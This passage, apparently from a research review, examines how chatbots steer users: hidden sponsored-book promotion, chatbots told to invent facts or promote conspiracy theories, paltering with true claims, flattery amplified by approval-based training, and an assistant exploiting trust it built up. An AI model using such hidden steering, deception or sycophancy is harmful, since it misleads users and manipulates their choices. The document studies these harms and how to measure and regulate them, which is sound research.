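Across the existing experiments, the topic, the chatbot's side and the notice all changed together. A better experiment would vary them independently. Half of the participants would discuss a policy and half a personal conflict. Within each topic, the chatbot would argue either for or against the participant's side, and half of the participants would see an intent disclosure stating the chatbot's instructions. Some people would again talk with a neutral chatbot, either with or without a notice.

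The table lacks the conversations that would be most informative, such as one in which people learn that the chatbot has instructions to convince them that they wronged their sister. If a warning's success depends on the topic, this disclosure should fail, as the sycophancy label seems to. If warnings fail when the chatbot agrees with people, this disclosure should succeed, and one about a chatbot that flatters people's political opinions should fail.

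Suppose the disclosure lowers influence by 0.25 standard deviations when the chatbot disagrees with people, as it roughly did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, and not at all when it agrees. Comparing these two reductions involves four groups, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.25² = 502

people in each, or 2,000 in total. The same 2,000 people could be used to test the role of topic, by comparing the disclosure's effect on policies with its effect on personal conflicts. The neutral groups would be extra.

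To test whether a disclosure works because it tells people something new, researchers could ask a random part of the sample beforehand what they think the chatbot is trying to do, then check whether the disclosure reduces the chatbot's influence mainly among those who guessed wrong.

Counterarguing is harder to separate from agreement, because a user who hears only agreement has nothing to argue against. Researchers could supply an objection by asking some of these users to write down the strongest complaint the other person could make about them. If the disclosure works only for people who have done this, flattered users need an objection as well as the disclosure. If it fails even for them, the obstacle is more likely that they don't want to correct a belief they enjoy.

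## Whether people notice the influence or learn to discount it

People would need warnings less if they could notice when a chatbot is steering them or learn from experience how far to rely on it. In recent experiments, most people missed hidden steering. They learned to discount a bad adviser only when someone told them, right after each conversation, that it had been wrong.

### Steering the choice of a book

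In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the others talked with a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

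Afterwards, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or steering, and those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those named books that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
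| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Among people who talked with the chatbot instructed to persuade and received no warning, only 22.3% perceived any bias. Those who did identified which books it had favoured with 80.1% accuracy. The low overall score (0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179) therefore comes mostly from people who perceived no bias. The search page's even lower score means little, because the page had hardly any influence to notice.

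The 35.1% for people who were shown a warning and labels is harder to interpret. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have considered sponsorship when they judged whether the model was biased. A shopper could notice every label and still answer that the model wasn't biased, reasonably thinking that an openly labelled promotion isn't bias.

The warning and labels lowered the rate at which people chose sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval, calculated from the standard errors, runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The unlabelled chatbot had pushed the rate 41 points above chance, so the warning and labels removed an estimated 14% of the chatbot's influence, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly a third. The 14% estimate is almost the same as the estimate for the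 sycophancy label's effect on people's belief that they were in the right.

Hiding the persuasion made it harder to notice but also cut the chatbot's influence by about half. A company that steers its customers secretly may therefore influence them less, as the field experiment on stealth persuasion also suggested.

People who chose a book under persuasion seemed to value it about as much as people in the other groups valued theirs. The researchers offered everyone $1 in place of the book, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no detectable difference between groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the sponsorship labels all along, so they had evidently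 not learned everything that mattered to them from the labels.

Salvi and colleagues take the first result as a sign that the chatbots created real interest in the books, since people who had only given in to pressure should have preferred the dollar. But the offer only tests whether someone values the book at more than a dollar. It can't show whether they would have preferred a different book, which shoppers have no way of noticing either.

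### When a rating stands in for awareness

Some researchers infer that people were unaware of being influenced, but don't ask them directly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant discussed four of these acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. For another four, they talked with a chatbot that kept to non-moral matters.

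The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above the midpoint of the 9-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. When it argued for leniency, ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and were 6.81 two weeks later among the 47 people who came back. When it argued for strictness, which happened with only 26 of those 47, ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and were 4.67 two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the influence.

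This conclusion doesn't follow, because people can like someone and find them convincing while knowing that person is arguing for a position. The comparison is also imprecise, with 53 participants. The test result for liking implies a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.49, so people may have liked one chatbot noticeably better than the other.

The size of the influence is uncertain too. The chatbot always argued for moving extreme ratings toward the middle, where they tend to drift on their own. Ratings of the comparison acts started near the middle, so they were likely to drift less. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this drift, called regression to the mean. A comparison with neutral conversations about acts with equally extreme starting ratings would have been more convincing.

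People can also misread which position an AI is taking. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 Americans judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's reply, and say which position the reply took. In surprisingly many cases, participants' judgement moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread it. Someone who misreads the AI's position and then tries to correct for its influence will adjust in the wrong direction.

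The most influential replies in that experiment were detailed and only moderately confident. Very confident replies also shifted people's views but were less likely to make them switch sides. Users who expect persuasive replies to sound boastfully certain would miss the more effective style.

### Why people misreport what moved them

Psychologists have long doubted that people can say what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own judgements. In one study, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

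Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their judgements by working out what would plausibly cause them. As evidence, they pointed out that people who only hear about a situation tend to give the same explanations as those who were in it. On this account, a person's explanation is right only when the true cause is obvious and plausible.

George Goethals and Richard Reckman ran an experiment on students' opinions about busing children to school to achieve racial integration. After a discussion that changed their opinions, students tended to remember having held the new opinion all along. People who misremember in this way don't notice the influence, because they think they haven't changed their minds.

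The argument suggests that people will notice a chatbot's influence when it comes from a striking fact, because that is an obvious and plausible reason to change one's mind. The conspiracy believers who told Costello and colleagues that evidence had persuaded them may well have been right, though they would probably have given the same answer if something else had persuaded them. People are less likely to think of what a chatbot left out, the order in which it listed the options, or how pleasant it was to hear that they were right.

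The shoppers and the book buyers may have missed the influence because each of them experienced only one arrangement, whereas the researchers could detect the effect only by comparing many people. Someone who chose a sponsored novel after a chat can't know what they would have chosen from a search page. Failing to report an influence therefore doesn't necessarily show a special lack of self-knowledge, but self-reports are still a poor measure of influence.

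### What exposing the tactics changed

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the US and UK sought everyday advice from GPT-4o. Some versions had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, or benign, such as pointing out cheaper options. Harmful aims changed beliefs more than benign ones. Giving the chatbot a profile of the user made no detectable difference.

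Shen and colleagues also asked participants how manipulative the chatbot had seemed, but don't report the answers, so it is unclear whether people who sensed the manipulation changed their beliefs less. They also tested whether software could detect the manipulation. Of nine scores from four earlier methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and only weakly (0.14). Models asked to predict each person's final belief did better, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 between predicted and actual change.

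Manipulative-looking language is a poor guide to how much a conversation is changing someone's mind. A user who watches for flattery and false urgency may be wary in harmless conversations but not notice when a conversation is changing their mind.

Smith and colleagues' experiment with DISARM, the tool that labels a chatbot's tactics during the conversation, gives a better idea of what users notice without help. People without the tool moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief the chatbot promoted. On average, they noticed some bias in its advice (4.30 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint) but still thought the chatbot had good intentions (5.02 out of 7).

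People who had DISARM moved 3.3 points, and rated the advice 5.55 for bias and the chatbot 3.51 for good intentions. The tool may have worked even better than these figures show, because some of the movement in both groups was probably regression to the mean. The researchers had offered each participant topics that were among those they believed in least. If regression accounted for all 3.3 points, the labels removed all of the chatbot's influence.

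Ratings and influence changed together here, but people's confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points out of 100 with or without the tool. Feeling surer after a conversation evidently doesn't indicate that someone resisted its influence.

People rarely questioned the chatbot's motives, even with its tactics labelled. The researchers classified 1,927 messages from people who had the tool. About 28% of the messages disputed the chatbot's claims, fewer than 5% challenged its intentions, and some 40% offered no resistance. People who sent more messages without resistance tended to move further towards the harmful belief (r = 0.28). This correlation doesn't show that the lack of resistance caused the movement, since people the chatbot had already convinced had little reason to object.

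DISARM labelled the tactics using the chatbot's own plan for each reply. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify them from the text alone. Two researchers who labelled the same 100 replies agreed only moderately (κ between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and a language model barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). If researchers who study manipulation agree only moderately on where it occurs, ordinary users are unlikely to spot it reliably while asking for advice.

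### Learning from an assistant's record

People who can't tell from a single conversation that an adviser is unreliable might still learn this over time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether they do.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, inventing facts if necessary. Over the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched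 to its answer.

The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about, and the assistant answered it correctly about half the time, regardless of its record. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the researchers randomly assigned the feedback. They also changed the fifth question to the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so every assistant argued for a wrong answer.

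| Fifth question and assistant's record | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant unsure (experiments 1 and 2)** | | |
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| **Participant confident and correct (experiment 3)** | | |
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People relied much less on the assistant that had misled them when they got feedback, but without feedback, an assistant's track record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the always-wrong assistant did better than the always-right one, by 48% to 38%, but with about 50 people in each group this could easily be chance (p = 0.35). A rough interval for the difference runs from 10 points in favor of the always-right assistant to 30 points in favor of the always-wrong one.

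Learning that an assistant is reliable can make people easier to mislead. Participants who received feedback had correctly learned to trust the assistant, and 67% of them then gave up a right answer the first time it argued for a wrong one, even though they had been about 95% sure of their answer. Without feedback, only 38% did. A chatbot that is honest for months and then starts to mislead could exploit the trust it had earned.

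Some participants in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a line stating the supposedly correct answer. With feedback, 25% switched to a reliable source's answer and 6% to an unreliable source's, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may simply be learning how reliable the assistant's answers are, and that conversation then makes the answers more persuasive.

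People without feedback could partly tell good arguments from bad ones. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. But they seem to have judged each false argument separately, without becoming warier of the assistant after rejecting about half of its wrong answers.

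In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, with feedback. On the first question where the adviser disagreed with them, before any adviser had a track record, 83% switched to the AI's answer and 50% to the human's. By the fifth conversation, 90% switched for an AI that had always been right and 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. People apparently start with a good deal of trust in AI and lower it when they see it make mistakes, so an assistant whose mistakes go undiscovered keeps that initial trust.

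These were short conversations about puzzles, and most participants were psychology students with nothing at stake. Five conversations may also be too few to learn much without help. However, an assistant that is wrong every time should be unusually easy to recognize as unreliable. The instructions in the early experiments also warned participants from the start that the adviser "may not always be correct" and told them to think critically.

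### What people say about an assistant they still follow

Jones and colleagues asked participants about the assistant after the last conversation, so readers can compare ratings with reliance in the same groups. Both ratings in the table are out of 7.

| Assistant's record | How often it was wrong | Likely to follow its advice in real life | Switched to its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With feedback (experiment 1)** | | | |
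| Always right | 3.0 | 4.1 | 95% |
| Right half the time | 4.6 | 3.9 | 80% |
| Always wrong | 5.6 | 2.5 | 61% |
| **Without feedback (experiment 2)** | | | |
| Always right | 3.0 | 4.5 | 90% |
| Right half the time | 4.0 | 3.9 | 88% |
| Always wrong | 4.0 | 3.9 | 89% |

With feedback, both ratings and reliance fell, but reliance fell less than the ratings might suggest. People said the always-wrong assistant was usually wrong and that they would be unlikely to follow its advice, but 61% of them had just followed it. About 40% would have been expected to switch by chance because they were so unsure of their own answers, so the assistant's remaining influence was perhaps 20 percentage points.

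Without feedback, people showed a perception-influence gap. They rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one, but switched to its answer just as readily. Switching rates were so high that a good record couldn't have raised them much, but a bad record could have lowered them substantially. The gap isn't firmly established, however. There were so few participants that reliance could have differed by up to about 14 points. In the third experiment, the assistant's record had no detectable effect on how often people without feedback thought it was wrong, although it did affect how deceptive and how persuasive they found it.

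Jones and colleagues offer two explanations for the second experiment. People may have had a vague sense that something was wrong, strong enough to affect their questionnaire answers but too weak to change their behaviour. Or they may have based their rating of the assistant on how often they had rejected its answers, in which case the rating could hardly have guided their behaviour.

Even with feedback, people couldn't tell why the assistant was wrong. Those whose assistant was always wrong rated honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and instructions to mislead them (5.9) as almost equally likely explanations. In the political experiments, people discounted a chatbot's arguments when they learned about its motive. Accuracy feedback doesn't seem to reveal the motive, so users who get only this feedback may stop trusting a chatbot's answers on one subject without suspecting a motive behind its answers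 on others.

### Which everyday questions give feedback

Some uses of a chatbot give people feedback as quick and clear as in these experiments. They soon find out whether code runs, whether a spreadsheet formula gives the right total, or whether instructions for unjamming a printer work. People will probably learn fairly well how far to trust a chatbot on tasks like these.

Jones and colleagues point out that much advice is hard to check. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take years to appear. A job application can fail for many reasons besides a bad covering letter. Historical, political and personal questions may never get a definite answer. People also tend to ask about things they don't know, so they are poorly equipped to catch errors.

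An invented example shows how much slower learning becomes when results are noisy. Suppose a good adviser's suggestions turn out well 90% of the time and a poor adviser's 50%. Each good result should multiply a user's odds that the adviser is poor by 0.5/0.9, and each bad result by 0.5/0.1. A poor adviser produces one of each in a typical pair of results, which multiplies the odds by

(0.5 / 0.9) × (0.5 / 0.1) = 2.8.

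At that rate, the odds grow tenfold after about five results. Now suppose that luck matters more, and a good adviser's suggestions turn out well only 60% of the time. A typical pair of results then multiplies the odds by

(0.5 / 0.6) × (0.5 / 0.4) = 1.04,

and the same tenfold increase takes about 113 results. Few people make 113 career decisions, and this user is assumed to remember every result and weigh it perfectly.

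Someone who reads a sponsored novel that a chatbot recommended finds out whether they like it, but not whether they would have enjoyed another one more. As long as the chatbot promotes reasonably good products, its customers could be satisfied every time and never discover that it was steering them.

The outcome of a quarrel can mislead people about whether a chatbot's advice was good. If a chatbot tells someone that they were right and they decide not to apologise to their sister, she may stay angry. They can easily take her anger as further proof that she is unreasonable, which makes the chatbot look perceptive. An apology might have ended the quarrel, but the chatbot didn't suggest one, so they won't find out.

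The topics on which researchers most fear AI influence, such as politics and personal conflict, are therefore among those where users are least likely to learn to resist it. Their experience with other tasks could even make them easier to influence. Someone whose chatbot has fixed their spreadsheets for a year has good reason to trust it, and may extend that trust to its opinion of a tax proposal.

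### Whether people learn over months

Some evidence suggests that ordinary use teaches people to be careful. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, frequent AI users seemed better at learning from a flattering chatbot without being misled by it. But the experiment didn't control how often people used AI, and frequent users may differ in other ways. Trust rose slightly over four weeks on Velez and colleagues' platform, but the researchers didn't vary the chatbot's reliability.

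To test whether people learn to discount an assistant's influence, researchers could give them one for three months and randomly vary its accuracy. One version would answer factual questions accurately, and the other would get a fifth of them wrong, but only on harmless subjects. Half the users of each version would get a message the next day listing any wrong answers. At the end, everyone would discuss an unfamiliar local policy with their assistant, which would either argue for one side or stay neutral. The difference in users' views of the policy after the two kinds of conversation would measure the assistant's influence on a question they can't check.

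Suppose the persuasive conversation moves users of the accurate assistant by 0.3 standard deviations, and a poor record halves that. Detecting the difference among users who received feedback would take

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.15² = 1,394

people in each of four groups. Asking for people's opinion of the policy beforehand would reduce this to about 710 if their answers before and after correlate at 0.7. With as many people again who received no feedback, the experiment would need about 5,700.

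If the poor record reduced the assistant's influence even among users who received no feedback, people would be learning from ordinary clues that don't emerge in only five short conversations. If it reduced influence only among users who received feedback, people would need someone to check answers for them. The experiment could also include a third group who used an unfamiliar assistant in the final conversation. If the accurate assistant then persuaded its regular users more than the unfamiliar one persuaded the third group, accuracy on questions people can check would be increasing its influence on questions nobody can check.

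## What to measure when assessing manipulation and epistemic harm

An evaluator of manipulation and epistemic harm can use five main kinds of evidence: users' ratings of the chatbot, manipulative tactics in its messages, changes in users' beliefs, the accuracy of their final beliefs, and what they do afterwards. These can support different conclusions, so a verdict on a chatbot depends heavily on which ones the evaluator chooses.

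### Counting tactics and measuring results

Google DeepMind has published the largest set of experiments on manipulation itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) separates two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from trying to bypass a person's ability to reason, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the person comes to believe or do something that goes against their own interests. The researchers estimate process harm by measuring how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity), and outcome harm by measuring how far it changes beliefs or behaviour (efficacy).

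Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided money between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. About a third read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked for at least five turns with a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to use manipulative tactics. They gave the other version the goal without any tactics, and told it not to deceive or invent anything.

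Afterwards, people could act on their choice, for example by signing a petition, donating part of a bonus to a campaign group, or investing a bonus in their chosen funds. At the end, the researchers revealed that the groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics from El-Sayed and Brown (2024), including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and maligning other people. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other version.

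Rates per reply can look reassuringly low. If each reply had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a tactic, a conversation with five replies would contain at least one with probability

1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ = 0.37.

At 30.3%, the probability would be 0.84. The real figures are probably lower because tactics are likely to cluster in certain conversations, but an evaluator should still report both rates.

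One version used manipulative tactics over three times as often as the other, but the researchers detected no difference in their effect on policy opinions. Both changed opinions more than the cards did. In finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening people's existing leanings, but not detectably better at reversing them or getting people to invest. In health, it reversed more preferences than the other version or the cards. More manipulation sometimes went with more influence, but not reliably enough for an evaluator to infer one from the other.

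Results for individual tactics were also mixed. People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned others or made the user doubt their surroundings. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these results for the number of correlations they tested. The direction of causation is also unclear, because a chatbot may use fear or guilt when someone is already resisting.

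Efficacy doesn't separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion either. More than nine in ten replies from the chatbot version with only a hidden goal contained none of the eight tactics, so ordinary arguments may have produced much of its influence. The comparison with cards also understates that influence, since the cards argued for one side too. The cards were unusually persuasive in health, where the researchers presented them as focus-group reviews, which may partly explain why the chatbot seemed weakest there.

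Results from one country may not apply to another. Indian participants were more willing than the others to commit to action on policy and health, but their beliefs strengthened less often. These comparisons combined the experimental conditions, so they show that people in different countries responded differently to the tasks. They don't show that the chatbot's advantage over the cards differed between countries.

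### When people prefer the chatbot that misleads them

A more serious weakness of user ratings is that they can be higher for a chatbot that leaves people worse informed. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. An AI model with web access classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

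| Model and instructions | People | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The changes are in points out of 100. There was no neutral group, so general drift could have inflated one column and shrunk the other. But drift could not have created the gap of nearly 26 points between the two groups in the first experiment.

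In that experiment, people rated the chatbot arguing for the theory higher than the one arguing against it, both for new information (6.15 vs. 5.14 out of 10) and for argument strength (4.11 vs. 3.84 out of 5). They also found it more collaborative and no more biased. Yet 26.5% of its checkable supporting claims were false, compared with 11.8% for the chatbot arguing against. Trust in AI rose after both conversations, and very slightly more after the one with the chatbot arguing for the theory. The second experiment gave similar results, though the difference in trust was no longer significant.

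One explanation is that participants already half believed the theory, so a chatbot that supported it was partly agreeing with them. The chatbot could also offer surprising material, while people have often already heard the arguments against a theory.

One of the paper's results contradicts this pattern. When Costello and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments, chatbots arguing against the theories scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on a composite of the ratings. For this to fit with the first two experiments, the last two would have to have favoured those chatbots by about 0.7 standard deviations. The sign of the pooled result may be wrong, since the researchers' own summary describes the misleading chatbots as better rated. Until someone resolves this, the evidence that people preferred the misleading chatbot comes from the first two experiments.

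The damage was reversible, at least in the short term. After people talked with the misleading chatbot in the first experiment, the researchers told them it might have lied, and another chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, most people who are misled never receive a correction, so an evaluator can't assume that the harm will be undone.

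### True claims and false conclusions

Checking a chatbot's claims one at a time would have missed part of the harm in these experiments. When GPT-4o argued for a theory, telling it to use only accurate arguments cut the share of false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief shrank by roughly two thirds. Some of this improvement came from the about 15% of conversations in which the chatbot didn't make the case it was assigned. In those, it often argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points.

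When the chatbot did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual influence. It could still palter, which means choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would explain them. Even in the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points. An evaluator therefore has to measure the accuracy of people's conclusions as well as that of the chatbot's claims.

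Model design can greatly alter a chatbot's effect on beliefs. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite the same instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

That experiment also shows why measuring belief is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Chatbots arguing for and against a theory changed beliefs by similar amounts, but their effects on willingness to post differed. Arguing against a theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while arguing for one raised it by at most 8.8 points, which was not statistically significant. People may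 be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they believe. However, the experiment measured only what people said they would post, not what they actually posted.

### What happens when developers train on approval

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the comparison of default, flattering and objective chatbots described earlier, found a similar conflict between accuracy and ratings. In Naveed and Fain's tests, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%. But among people who discussed policies with a chatbot, those who used the objective version trusted their chatbot less than those who used the default version (3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26) and were less satisfied.

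This doesn't show that people knowingly prefer errors. The researchers measured accuracy on separate test questions, so the 200 participants never saw those mistakes. The objective version also had instructions to point out problems in users' reasoning, and people may have disliked how it disagreed with them.

The conflict matters more when developers use approval to train a chatbot. In a common method, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model to predict which reply people will prefer. The developers then adjust the chatbot to write replies that this model scores highly. Naveed and Fain cite earlier evidence that people can prefer replies that agree with them even when those replies are no more truthful.

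An invented example shows how training can magnify a small preference. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to give an agreeable reply or an accurate one, and 55% of people prefer the agreeable reply. In the standard mathematical treatment, training multiplies the odds of that reply by

(0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β),

where β measures how strongly training holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise 7.4-fold, and the chatbot gives the agreeable reply 88% of the time. Nearly half of users preferred accuracy, but few of them will now get it.

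In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Developers can counteract this problem by rewarding accuracy separately or having trained reviewers check replies. But if a company uses user approval both to train a chatbot and to evaluate it, the flattery will look like an improvement.

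### Why rated persuasiveness misleads

Asking people how persuasive a chatbot was may be a poor way to measure its influence. Research on health campaigns suggests that such judgments don't reliably identify which of two messages has more influence. In a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that the message people judged more effective was actually more effective in only 58% of cases, which was not significantly better than guessing.

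Other researchers had drawn the opposite conclusion. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of messages and their attitudes. The findings are compatible, because a correlation across people shows whether those who rate a message highly also tend to be more persuaded, not which message persuades more.

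Suppose two chatbots have three users each:

| | Ratings out of 10 | Average | Shifts in belief (points) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot 1 | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 4, 8, 12 | 8 |
| Chatbot 2 | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 2, 6, 10 | 6 |

Across the six users, trust ratings and belief shifts have a correlation of 0.83, but the chatbot with the higher average rating has less influence. Readers of a study that reports only the correlation would not learn this.

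Measured changes in attitudes and intentions are better guides to behaviour. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* summarises another of O'Keefe's reviews, which covered 317 studies. When two messages were compared, the one that changed attitudes more also changed behaviour more in 49 of 60 comparisons, and the one that changed intentions more also changed behaviour more in 102 of 109. So intentions usually show which message will change behaviour more, although they may not show by how much.

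### What the rules count as manipulation

The EU has two sets of rules on manipulation, and an evaluator would need different evidence for each. Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. According to the law firm Wiggin, the ban covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The techniques must be intended to distort behaviour or have that effect, and they must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

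The ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intended to deceive, according to DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the European Commission's non-binding guidelines. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which can appeal to reason and emotion but explains the system's objectives. If a chatbot argues honestly for a goal it hides, its arguments would therefore not clearly count as lawful persuasion, though the ban would still require a prohibited technique and significant harm.

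Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists factors for assessing it, including severity, scale, the vulnerability of those affected, and whether the harm can be reversed. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. This is roughly twice the maximum for breaking the labelling rules.

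A change of belief alone would not establish a breach of Article 5. But researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to find out whether a chatbot would, so Akbulut and colleagues used small bonuses and fictitious products as a proxy. An evaluator then has to argue that results from an experiment with a few dollars at stake also apply to decisions about someone's savings or health.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code for complying with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to the most advanced models and defines harmful manipulation as the risk of strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This definition could cover a chatbot that slightly shifts millions of people's opinions, even if it doesn't significantly harm any one of them. But if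 a chatbot persuades one vulnerable user to do something ruinous, it might breach Article 5 of the Act without posing the kind of risk the code describes.

Companies that sign the code agree to test models rigorously enough for others to reproduce the results, and to judge how well those results apply outside the test. They must try to draw out a model's full abilities at least as well as likely misusers could. In most cases, they must also bring in independent evaluators. The details for manipulation are not yet settled. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the signatories' taskforce discussed how to define realistic test scenarios.

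### What companies test

Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro cover both propensity and efficacy. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from advanced models. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) called the threshold exploratory and said it based its manipulation tests on the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues.

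In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and often required society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi found this argument unconvincing (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does include a risk tier for harmful manipulation, though, alongside the three other risks that the Code of Practice specifies.

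A company that considers manipulation a risk still has to decide what result would be unacceptable. Limiting influence alone would penalise a chatbot that is good at correcting mistakes, but if the company limited tactics instead, it would miss a chatbot that calmly misleads people with selected facts.

### Two chatbots with the same trust rating

A hypothetical assessment shows how the measures can give conflicting results. Researchers recruit 1,200 people who are considering a savings account that the government does not insure, but who are unsure whether it is insured. They randomly assign 400 people to chatbot A, which argues that the account is uninsured, 400 to chatbot B, which argues that it is insured, and 400 to a neutral chat about gardening. Afterwards, everyone decides how much of a £10 bonus to put in the account.

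| Measure | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Neutral chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot (1–7) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Replies with a manipulative tactic | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| Accurate factual claims about the account | 90% | 88% | none made |
| Belief that the account is insured, before (0–100) | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| The same belief, after | 38 | 66 | 52 |
| Influence (points) | −14 | +14 | – |
| Distance from the truth, compared with neutral chat | 14 less | 14 more | – |
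| Bonus put in the account | £2.10 | £4.60 | £3.50 |

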